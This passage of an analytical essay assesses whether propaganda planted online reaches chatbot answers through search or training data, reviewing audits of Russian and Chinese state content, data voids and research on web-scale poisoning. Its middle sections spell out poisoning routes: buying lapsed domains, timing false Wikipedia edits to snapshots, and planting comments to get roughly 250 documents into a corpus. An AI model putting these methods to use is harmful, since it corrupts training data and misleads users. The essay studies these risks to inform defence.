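The Latvian results also complicate the explanation that Alyukov and colleagues prefer. Hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, but if data voids were the cause, they would appear most often on topics with little coverage. The results probably differ because the studies counted different things. Large state outlets write about every major subject and rank well in Russian-language searches, while a network of copied articles appears mainly when a question matches a detail nobody else has covered.

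### How the questions determine the rate

Published rates range from 5% to about 70%, and much of the difference comes from what the auditors asked. An experiment by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, shows this most clearly. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) used three questions on each of five topics related to the war in Ukraine. On military recruitment, the neutral question asked whether Ukraine was having trouble finding soldiers. The biased version asked when Ukraine would surrender, given its recruitment problems. In the malicious version, a supposed journalist requested examples of Ukrainian conduct such as grabbing men off the street to conscript them.

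Four chatbots, asked the questions in five languages, gave 300 answers. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% to biased ones and 24% to malicious ones. An auditor who asked only malicious questions would therefore have reported more than twice the rate of one who asked the same chatbots only neutral questions on the same topics. The language of the questions made little difference, but Russian was not one of the five.

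Phrasing probably explains part of the gap between NewsGuard's 33% and the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found. Only a third of NewsGuard's prompts were neutral, whereas all 13 questions in the later study asked whether something was true. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends its use of leading and malicious prompts on the grounds that some people ask chatbots to confirm what they already think and propagandists use them to write false stories. Both uses are real and are good reasons to test a chatbot's safeguards. But pre-seeding is meant to reach ordinary people who ask ordinary questions, so the rate for neutral prompts is the relevant measure of its effect.

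The choice of subject makes an even larger difference. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), used questions built from known data voids and found that two models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers. By contrast, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that many chatbots with search correctly answered 94–96% of factual questions about that day's news. Most errors came from failing to find the right page.

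Auditors also disagree about what to count. Only two links in the 300 answers that Maristany de las Casas collected led to the Pravda network, but 18% of those answers cited some Russian state-attributed source. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Washington think tank FDD, uses a still wider definition. It reports that major AI platforms cite propaganda "aligned with the interests of U.S. adversaries" in most of their answers about international conflicts. None of these figures measures how often a chatbot says something false, though someone could quote any of them as the rate at which chatbots spread propaganda.

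The age of a story matters too. NewsGuard argues that replications find lower rates because they come later, after reliable outlets have published corrections, while its own audits test claims in the month they are spreading. This doesn't describe its Pravda audit well, since some of the 15 stories dated from 2022, but it is a fair point about the retest by Alyukov and colleagues. NewsGuard had just identified five of the 13 claims in that retest as false in a widely read report. In November 2025, Alena Radina, a media researcher writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), tried two of the same stories on ChatGPT and Copilot. Both chatbots called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers.

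Newer stories do seem harder for chatbots. In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots with search on 15 false narratives that had first appeared since December 2025, asking one neutral and one leading question about each. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. The standard was high, since an answer had to correct the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Even so, the first page of results from ordinary search engines left false narratives unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. Google objected that such questions are "rare" in normal use. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check, which is why Alyukov and colleagues want AI companies to publish aggregated data on what people ask.

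Even a rising rate may not mean that propaganda is more successful. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* summarises a NewsGuard audit from August 2025, which found that chatbots spread false claims in response to 35% of prompts about controversial news, up from 18% a year earlier. But in 2024 the chatbots refused to answer 31% of the prompts, and in 2025, with access to live search, they refused none. Among the prompts they answered, the rate rose from about 26% to 35%. Roughly half of the increase therefore came from chatbots answering questions they used to decline.

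### Training data and obscure events

These audits mostly tested assistants that could search the web, on a war that journalists cover every day, and both conditions make it easier to answer correctly. An assistant with search can find a fact-check and rely on it, so a correct answer doesn't rule out that the model learned the false claim in training. The Pravda articles that DFRLab found in Common Crawl could still affect a model running without search. The yes-or-no scoring that Alyukov and colleagues used would also have missed most changes of tone, which Waight and colleagues mainly measured.

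NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi acknowledged in Lawfare in June 2025 that chatbots do well on heavily covered events such as the killings in Bucha, but thought they have trouble where credible reporting is scarce or scattered across several languages. A recent American case fits this view. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The story was too new for the models to have learned it in training, so this was a failure of search. But it shows that a low average rate of repeating falsehoods about Ukraine does little to protect a candidate who becomes the subject of a new lie.

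Sceptics can reply that none of this shows that seeding works. They can argue that anyone who claims an effect should have to show it, because someone can always say that the influence lies where the auditors have not looked. They can also point out that curation and post-training both tend to work against seeding. Exaggerating the danger can also do harm. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often overstate their own influence to confuse researchers and justify their budgets. Dougan, the propagandist in Moscow, has said that his websites "infected approximately 35 per cent of all worldwide artificial intelligence". The figure is so close to NewsGuard's that he may have taken it from there.

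This is a strong reply to NewsGuard's claims about training, but a weaker one to the experiments by Waight and colleagues. The burden of proof is still on those who say that seeding works for a campaign aimed at a single event. But sceptics who say that it fails also need evidence, and audits of assistants with search cannot establish either claim. Maristany de las Casas is more careful, and says that outsiders have too little access to data to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

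Researchers could run a better test with existing methods. They could use software like Greene and Shapiro's to ask about one event with search turned off, and compare the answers of models whose training cutoffs fall before and after a known campaign. They would also need to ask about similar events that no campaign had targeted, since newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

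## The view that seeding works where little else is written

Alyukov and colleagues attributed many of the Pravda links they found to data voids, and offered this as a reason not to worry much about grooming. Others treat the same explanation as a warning. They argue that planted text usually has little effect on models' answers when a subject has good coverage, which would explain why Greene and Shapiro found so few answers that agreed with the Kremlin. But they think it often does shape answers on subjects that hardly anyone else has written about, and an event that has not happened yet can easily be one of them.

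### Where the idea comes from

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void". *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) uses it for search terms with little or no relevant material, or only bad material. Its first example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Most of the top results for it were pages that weather and property sites generate automatically for every town. Almost nobody searched for the name, and Golebiewski and boyd thought someone could fairly easily get a new page onto the first screen of results. Fewer than 3% of Bing searches led anyone to the second screen.

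In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, danah boyd recalls that search engines of the time also never indicated to users that there was not enough information, and always tried to return something.

A longer report by Golebiewski and boyd (2019), also called *Data Voids*, lists five types, of which breaking news and newly coined terms matter most for pre-seeding. The breaking-news example is Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town where a gunman attacked a church on 5 November 2017. Hardly anyone had searched for the town before that day, and few pages mentioned it. Within hours, people with a political agenda were posting claims linking the town, and then the gunman, to the left-wing Antifa movement. The claim reached the first page of search results. Newsweek ran a headline that attributed it to far-right media, but search engines cut off the part of the headline with the attribution.

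These people began after the shooting, so they were not pre-seeding, but a lead of only a few hours over reporters was enough. Pages that already used the town's name would have had a longer head start, but nobody could have known which town to write about. Before a scheduled event, publishers know which names to use. A search engine looks for pages that match the words in a query, so until journalists publish, pages that already name the candidate or the voting machine are among the few it can return.

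The phrase "crisis actors" is closer to pre-seeding. Members of conspiracy forums coined it after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, to claim that survivors and grieving parents were performers. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, a CNN presenter asked a student about the theory so that he could deny it. Other programmes picked up the phrase, and people searched for it. Golebiewski and boyd, quoted in Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019), explain that these people found conspiracy material "staged over multiple years". It came first in nearly every search until debunking videos began to overtake it. The material was online long before the Parkland shooting sent people looking for it, and its creators had not needed to predict that shooting.

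### Questions about places nobody covers

On 12 October 2026, GDI published the most direct test of how chatbots handle data voids. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 and the French model Mistral Large about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

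The models did not always endorse the claims they repeated. Of the answers in which Claude repeated a claim, 28% presented it as true and 60% flagged or contradicted it. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and 20%. Answers that presented a claim as true made up roughly 20% of all Claude's answers on such claims and roughly 34% of Mistral's.

One question asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. According to GDI, it had not, and only Russian state-aligned sites carried the story. Mistral answered yes, citing the Russian Ministry of Defence without a caveat. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and said that every report it had found came from Russian state media, with no independent confirmation. That is about as good an answer as those sources allow, but it still seems to count towards the 70% under GDI's definitions, so the shares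 presented as true are the better measure of harm. GDI asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times and got eight different answers, ranging from "no evidence" to a flat statement that the village had fallen.

GDI chose questions about voids, so its 70% is not a general rate. Demos, a think tank, collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52% refuted them. The two studies used different models and scoring, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of a void. GDI's study can't measure it either, because it didn't test the same two models on well-covered claims from the same sites.

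GDI also tested a remedy by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches and comparing 34 pairs of answers, with and without the list. The sites appeared in the search results behind 30 of the 34 answers without the list and behind one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), and GDI notes that the sample is too small to show a difference.

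A larger sample might reveal some benefit, and the claims may have reached Claude through sites that were not on the list. Waight and colleagues similarly found that most official Chinese wording in a training corpus came from unofficial sites. GDI never saw Mistral read TASS, RT or Sputnik, the main Russian state outlets, yet Mistral presented claims as true more often than Claude, which did read them. A developer can block a site when a model searches, as DFRLab points out, but the site's story may still reach the model through other sites. Golebiewski and boyd had already argued in 2018 that removing bad pages does little good unless someone writes better ones to replace them.

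Publishing accurate content does not always correct chatbots' answers quickly. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims before and after publishing articles on them. Several chatbots gave misinformation both times.

### One planted page

In GDI's test and most of the earlier audits, nobody knows for certain where a chatbot got a claim that several sites carry. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* by writing the pages themselves. They constructed 56 data voids in five topic areas, published one page on each, and then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

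Chatbots used content from the planted page, or linked to it, in 31% of answers. The rate was 42.3% when the researchers excluded the pages that search engines were least likely to find. Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited a planted page included a warning, so around 22% of all answers passed on planted content without one. Sceptical questions helped slightly. The study could rule out a large effect of tone or of the choice of chatbot, but not a small one.

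This is the best evidence that a chatbot is easy to mislead on a topic with little written about it, because the researchers controlled the content and a single page was often enough. But even with almost nothing to compete against, the planted page was absent from 69% of answers. The questions also included the planted terms or framing, as if someone had already told the user about an invented supplement and urged them to look it up. A parent who asks which supplements are safe for children would not be asking about a topic with so little written on it. A publisher writing about an election has less need to prompt people to search, since voters will look up the candidates' names anyway.

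Like GDI, Guerra and colleagues did not include well-covered subjects for comparison. They also excluded attacks on training data, so their results apply only to search.

### Two routes into an answer

Text published after a model's knowledge cutoff can affect its answers only if the model finds it through search or someone includes it in the prompt. The Volnoye claim dates from July 2026 and Mistral's answers from August, which is too soon for training to explain them. Text written before an event, however, can already be in the model's weights when the event takes place.

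A model that relies only on its weights can deny a recent event, as ChatGPT did in January 2026. American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Wired asked ChatGPT about it within hours, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that the version Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024. Two days later, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The article argues that the real fault was not searching the first time, which seems right. Perplexity made a similar mistake on the morning of 3 January, but Claude and Google did not, as Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

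Nobody had seeded anything in this case. ChatGPT's training data covered Maduro's presidency but not his capture, and the model relied on what it had learned about him as president without treating the missing news as a gap in its knowledge. The model with the July cutoff in the counting machine example would be in a similar position if it failed to search on election night, except that most of what it had learned about the machines would have come from the group that planted the pages.

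*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* tested models on multiple-choice questions about that day's news. Accuracy was 89–97% with search and 51–61% without it, while guessing among the five options would give 20%. Without search, the models were therefore inferring a good deal about new events from older knowledge or from the wording of the options. Planted text could affect the inferences that came from older knowledge.

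Search results depend on what is online when someone asks, so a good news report can close a void the same day. A void in training depends on everything in the corpus at the cutoff, and its effect remains in the model's weights for as long as people use that model. A fact-check published a week after the cutoff can improve search results at once, but it doesn't change what the model has learned. Copies matter more in search, where they can crowd out other results, than in training, where deduplication removes most of them.

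A model that searches can also detect how little it has found, as Claude did with Volnoye. A model answering from memory has no search results to inspect and usually cannot trace a claim to the page it came from. *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026), a column in the same magazine, Columbia Journalism Review, calls this loss of sources "a journalist's worst nightmare". The worry about sources is fair, but the column overstates how readily text gets into training data, since it describes anything a chatbot takes in as ending up there.

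Experiments suggest that models absorb planted claims more easily on subjects they have learned little about, so voids may matter in training as well as in search. But almost all the evidence from real chatbots and real events concerns search.

### Large events and small ones

If this view is correct, planted text about a large event should affect answers through search for a few hours, or perhaps a day, and its effect should then fade as reporters catch up. Even a world event goes through a period with little reporting. *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes* describes AI-generated images and old footage drawing millions of views in the first hours after the raid. Chatbots do much better once the reporting exists. NPR and NewsGuard tested them on false stories, including one that blamed Ukraine for damage to a historic monastery that Russia had shelled,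 an event with plenty of coverage. The chatbots debunked most of the stories.

Reporters may never write enough about a small event, such as a mayoral election or a trial in a provincial court, to outweigh what was published before it. Nieman Lab describes a 2004 contest to top Google's results for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase the organisers had made up. A blogger won with a single post, which was still the first result 15 years later because hardly anyone had a reason to write about the phrase again. A planted account of a minor trial could last as long, and each new model might learn it.

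How much is written about an event also depends on the language. In the study of same-day news, chatbots correctly answered 79% of questions from the BBC's Hindi service, compared with 89–91% for the other five services. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. So an event followed by hundreds of millions of people can still get little coverage in the sources a chatbot uses.

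Armenia may offer an example from a much smaller country. In March 2026, fake videos showed foreign rock musicians criticising the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, and the news outlet CivilNet debunked them. Months later, *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) reported that four chatbots, when asked whether world-famous artists had criticised Pashinyan, said yes in 11 of 24 answers. But the chatbots may have been guessing or using material other than the fake videos, because the question was broad and one of Claude's answers named a musician who was not one of the two whose fake videos the article describes.

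Large events also include subjects that few people write about. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue points out in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) that American voting rules differ from state to state, often from county to county, and can change between elections. Thousands of reporters may cover the national result while nobody writes about how one county checks signatures. Someone who wants to undermine trust in the vote could concentrate on such details.

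The simplest way to refute this view would be to plant similar claims about obscure and well-covered subjects and find that models repeated them equally often. The Latvian election study is already some evidence against it, because hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. The Chinese evidence also counts against it, because much has been written about Chinese politics and state media still seems to influence what models say about it. Defenders can answer that censorship leaves few competing accounts in Chinese. For training, the view would be wrong if a fixed number of planted pages could change what a model learns about an event regardless of how much other text it was trained on, since large events would then be as vulnerable as small ones.

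Better models could also make the view outdated. If every chatbot treated thin sourcing as Claude did in the Volnoye answer, a void would do much less damage through search. Mistral's answers show that not every chatbot does, and even Claude presented a claim as true in about a fifth of its answers.

The view is also easy to defend after the fact, because someone can label a subject a void whenever a chatbot fails on it and well covered whenever it succeeds. To avoid this, researchers have to measure how much reliable material exists on a subject before they question the chatbot about it. GDI at least chose its topics in advance for their lack of coverage. A fuller test would include topics with a little coverage and topics with a lot, to show how much reliable writing it takes to stop planted text from working.

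## Whether seeded pages reach the training data

A page cannot change a model's weights if no crawler fetches it or a filter removes it, even if it is the only page on its subject. For a long time, researchers studying data poisoning did not test how harmful text or images would get into a dataset. They added the material themselves and measured the effect on a model trained on it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could get anything into a dataset that other people were going to use.

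### Lapsed domains and timed edits

Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could put chosen content into training datasets, and that for some datasets this was cheap. Many collections of captioned images are only lists of web addresses, because copying the images would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants the collection downloads each image from its address. When the owner of a listed website stops paying for its domain name, somebody else can buy the name and put a different image at the old address, and everyone who downloads the collection after that gets the new image. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million images each. They bought a few lapsed domains, served no images from them, and over six months counted more than 800 downloads that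 a malicious owner could have corrupted. They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this and found none.

Lapsed domains are a smaller problem for text, because Common Crawl stores the pages themselves and a new owner cannot change an old crawl. The team's work on Wikipedia is closer to pre-seeding. Wikipedia discourages crawling of its live site, so it regularly publishes a complete copy that developers train on. Volunteers quickly undo most vandalism on the live site, but if a false sentence is there when the copying software reaches the article, it stays in that copy permanently, even if an editor deletes it from the site a few minutes later. Developers can keep using an old copy for years, as the Olmo 3 team did.

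Wikipedia articles were copied in a regular pattern, so the researchers could predict when most of them would be copied to within about half an hour. Using records of past edits, and making none themselves, they estimated that well-timed false edits could have entered 6.5% of English articles. Of the 35 other language editions they analysed, 22 were more exposed than the English one. The 6.5% figure is theoretical because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans offenders, but someone trying to influence what models learn about one election would need to edit only a handful of articles.

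After the researchers reported these weaknesses, the makers of six image datasets published a digital fingerprint for each image, which lets download software discard any image that has changed. This check also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize and recompress them. Of 3.3 million images in one collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back until editors have had time to correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught in time from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

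Carlini and colleagues had no comparable remedy for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors to revert bad changes. Ordinary pages also change so much that a change is not suspicious. One idea they raise is to trust material only if it appears on many different sites. That would work badly against the Pravda network, which puts the same stories on dozens of sites, unless developers could tell that one operator ran them all.

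### The odds for a planted comment

Text on the open web has no guaranteed way into a corpus, so the best anyone can do is estimate its chances. Graf and colleagues call their three-step estimate HALFLIFE:

P(included) = P(placed) × P(captured, if placed) × P(kept, if placed and captured)

The researchers tested comment sections, where outsiders can add text to all kinds of websites. In a sample of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl, 3.4% had comments. The researchers took saved copies of such pages, replaced the real comments with short planted questions and answers, and ran the extraction software used for Olmo 3's corpus. The planted text survived extraction 71.9% of the time. They then applied that corpus's filters. Rules on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained.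 Together, the filters kept 5.5% of the pages.

The estimate is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13% of attempts. At that rate, someone would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the corpus, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could make that many.

The figure has errors in both directions. It counts an attempt on every page, including the 96.6% that have no comments, where nobody would try. For a page with comments, the chance is about 4%. But the researchers tested posting only on private copies of common website software, so their estimate leaves out most spam filters and all human moderators. In a separate count, fewer than a quarter of pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. The sample also consisted of pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, whereas a new comment can't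 be collected until the crawler returns. The data filters came from one open project, and a commercial developer's might keep far more or far less.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus, which is 0.067%. But the 0.13% figure applies only if somebody tries every page in the crawl. In a crawl the size of August 2026's, a campaign would have to post on all of the roughly 73 million pages with comment sections. The first percentage is also a share of crawled pages, while the second is a share of documents in a finished collection. The comparison shows how small Wikipedia's share of the documents is, but it is a poor guide to what a real campaign could achieve.

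Anyone can pay to put an advertisement on thousands of reputable sites, but its text is unlikely to reach the training data through Common Crawl. The advertisement usually loads separately, after the page does, and Common Crawl's crawler does not wait for it. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots in the crawl but no text advertisements. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, they still found no advertiser's words in the text of the page.

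Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. This removes most backdoors. A trigger phrase survived rewriting in 6.7% of documents, and strings of random characters in 1.2%. But a planted claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting is supposed to preserve a text's meaning, including any false claims. Pre-seeded text consists of ordinary claims, so rewriting offers less protection against it than against a backdoor.

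### A site of one's own

The group that publishes 300 pages about counting machines owns its website, so it can be sure of placing its text without using comment sections. But a crawler still has to find the site, and each page has to pass the filters without help from a respectable article above it.

Crawlers may well miss a new site. *Common Crawl's Impact on Generative AI* (Baack, 2024) quotes Common Crawl's main engineer as saying that the archive's share of all web addresses is "very, very small". The odds for an average new site are unknown. Some evidence comes from people who dislike AI companies and publish text for crawlers to spoil the companies' data or waste their money. Some of their sites generate endless nonsense, and others serve plausible articles and code with deliberate mistakes. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified eight such sites from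 Reddit discussions and searched for their output in Common Crawl's releases for the first half of 2026.

They found it in 704 captures from three of the eight sites. Of the other five, one blocked AI crawlers, one loaded its text by script, as Glassbridge does, one returned only a message that the crawler was making too many requests, one served ordinary blog posts, and one had no record in the archive. The developers of the tools ran all three successful sites, so a less prominent site might do worse. One site reused a small stock of pages under many addresses, so its 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents.

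Zhang and colleagues then rebuilt the published filters of three well-known open corpora and measured how much of each kind of text they kept.

| Corpus whose filters they used | Ordinary crawled pages | Text with deliberate errors | Text already in FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 8.7% | 13.0% | 84.8% |
| C4 | 15.3% | 50.8% | 79.6% |
| DCLM | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The deliberately wrong text passed two of the three sets of filters at a higher rate than ordinary pages, mainly because all three corpora are English and only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were, while the wrong text was written in English. The researchers checked a sample of the wrong text by hand and found at least one error, such as a made-up fact or faulty logic, in 69.6% of the documents. The filters removed some of this text for its form, but none of it for being wrong. They check things like language, layout and style,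 so they help against spam and gibberish but not against a fluent false article.

The choice of filters affects whether a page is kept far more than the truth of its text does. If only English pages pass, these rates imply that FineWeb's filters keep about three in ten ordinary English pages, C4's about half, and DCLM's fewer than one in a hundred. If a crawler fetched all 300 of the group's pages and they were of average quality, about 90 would pass FineWeb's filters, 160 would pass C4's, and 2 would pass DCLM's. Outsiders rarely know which kind of filter a commercial developer uses, so they cannot narrow this range much.

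Filters that remove the same proportion of every source's pages also leave each source's share of the text unchanged. If the group wrote three-quarters of the text about the machines, and the filters remove 70% of its pages and 70% of everyone else's, the group's pages still make up three-quarters of what remains. The losses matter if a model needs some minimum number of documents to learn a claim, but not if learning depends on the share of documents on the topic that make the claim.

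Zhang and colleagues traced one document from a website through Common Crawl into FineWeb. Common Crawl had captured 53 pages from a nonsense-generating site in 2025. The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb built from two of the 2025 crawls, more than 443 million documents that could have included 36 of the pages. They found one, which contained the phrase "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas" and had a timestamp matching Common Crawl's capture to the second. One page in 36 is close to the 3% they had predicted for this site using their rebuilt filters, which is some evidence that the other rates in the table are realistic.

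### Propaganda in the archive

DFRLab's audit looked for actual propaganda and found that some of it got further towards the training data than the rest. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks the crawler had begun to rate the site as more valuable, and the site's settings also help crawlers find its articles. A network with hardly any human readers can therefore get many pages into the archive.

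The audit doesn't show that the pages got any further. DFRLab writes that this concentration "will almost certainly skew" what models say about subjects important to Russian foreign policy, but the evidence doesn't support that much certainty. Forty thousand pages would be one in 50,000 of the pages in one monthly crawl, even before deduplication. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned them because it used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta whose training data ends in December 2023, before most of the articles existed.

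The RT article did reach a model, Llama, which recited it nearly verbatim. The article was about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, a false story that the Kremlin has promoted for years, and Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times in 2023. DFRLab attributes the recitation to this repeated archiving, which is plausible because not every developer removes duplicates across crawls. FineWeb's makers, for example, remove them only within each crawl. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million articles from state media in FineWeb and its multilingual sister corpus, and calculated that removing duplicates across crawls would leave 58 million. A page that stays online for a year can therefore enter a corpus several times without its publisher doing anything more. But Meta removes duplicates itself, and other websites may have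 copied the article, so the 17 captures may not fully explain the recitation.

DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any pages from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the long-running Russian campaign Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 of them during 2023. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or Llama may have trained on them without memorising them, since models tend to reproduce only text that appears many times in their training data. Failure to reproduce a text is therefore only weak evidence that it was not in the training data. The case does show that the number of archived pages is a poor guide to what a model will have memorised, since one RT article left a clearer trace than all of these pages.

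Llama also reproduced none of the Glassbridge articles, which Common Crawl had stored as empty pages. But some of the same websites carried paid press releases, which loaded as ordinary text. One of them, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, promoted a documentary about the Iraq war to coincide with an American-led summit on democracy in March 2023. Llama completed it almost word for word, and supplied correct phone numbers and addresses from other releases. Companies distribute press releases to many sites at once, so Llama may have learned these elsewhere, but the contrast suggests that a technical accident kept the articles out, rather than anyone recognising them as propaganda.

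The CGTN release also comes closest to pre-seeding of anything in the audit, because its publisher timed it for a scheduled event. But as with the RT article, DFRLab tested only whether models could recite it.

Propaganda can also reach training data indirectly, for example through Wikipedia. DFRLab and the Finnish firm CheckFirst found in 2025 that links from Wikipedia and X to Pravda sites had multiplied since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

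### Removing propaganda deliberately

DFRLab recommends that developers audit archives such as Common Crawl and remove propaganda before training. At least one developer, the Latvian language technology company Tilde, has tried to do this. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's model, which has 30 billion parameters and covers 34 European languages. Tilde used lists of banned websites. Regulators such as Latvia's media council made this easier by ordering restrictions on access to such sites.

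After applying the lists, the team still found strongly anti-Western material and propaganda against Ukraine in the remaining Russian text. So they sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. In total they removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

It is not surprising that the lists missed so much, since only 12% of the matches that Waight and colleagues found for official Chinese wording were on known government or news sites. In a newer count, Li and colleagues searched by web address, as a blocklist does, and found that state outlets made up 0.2% of the Chinese pages in their corpus. That is almost exactly 12% of the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found by searching for the wording itself. The two teams used different corpora and different lists of outlets, so the agreement may be partly luck.

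Deleting whole topics removes the copies, but also accurate Russian-language reporting, including work by exiled journalists and historians. A model trained on the remaining text will have less information in Russian about the war, which could create a data void. Bergmanis and colleagues do not report testing for this. Deleting whole topics may still be reasonable for a small developer with limited staff, but it would be a poor choice for a company whose users expect answers about current events.

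### Reliable sites are leaving

While some developers try to keep propaganda out of training data, many reliable news publishers are using robots.txt to ask AI crawlers to stay away, because they do not want AI companies to use their work without paying. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared the robots.txt files of 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites, classified using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of news sources. In 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites.

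The gap in blocking between reputable and misinformation sites is recent. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced its crawler GPTBot, 23% of reputable sites blocked an AI crawler. The share reached about 50% by January 2024 and then rose more slowly. Among misinformation sites, it rose from 4.6% in September 2023 to 9.2% in May 2025. Common Crawl's crawler was among the most frequently blocked. By May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable sites and 3.1% of the misinformation sites blocked it.

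In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) reached nearly the same result. They found that 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting disallowed GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. This result is not fully independent of the earlier one, because both use the same organisation's ratings. Another organisation might rate some outlets differently, but the gap is so wide that reclassifying them would be unlikely to close it. The ratings also mostly cover English-language sites.

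A robots.txt file is a request that crawlers can ignore, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests from 2025 in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Some sites also block crawlers outright, and reputable and misinformation sites differed much less in this than in their robots.txt rules. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests labelled as coming from Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused them. Few of the misinformation sites mention AI crawlers in their robots.txt files, so they may be using general protection against bots. Whatever the reason, judging misinformation sites by their robots.txt files alone would overestimate how open they are to crawlers.

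Some evidence suggests that blocking has already changed training corpora. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared FineWeb's text from 2020 with its text from 2025 and found that the share from highly rated news sources had fallen from 0.46% to 0.26%. Li and colleagues studied state-funded media, which include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets like RT. Among English pages from these media in FineWeb, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% by 2025. Most of the recent rise came after mid-2024, when the number of pages from independent broadcasters fell to a fraction of its earlier level while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out of crawling.

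The 93% figure depends on 2025 ratings, which Li and colleagues applied to every year. Those ratings had just moved the American agency behind Voice of America from independent to controlled. With 2022 ratings, the share still rises steeply, from 33% to 82%. Both figures are shares of state media pages, which made up only 0.19% of FineWeb's English pages in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013. State media has a much larger share in smaller languages. It supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the multilingual corpus and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, mostly from controlled outlets. A story planted in one of these languages would enter a corpus where a government already wrote a good part of the news.

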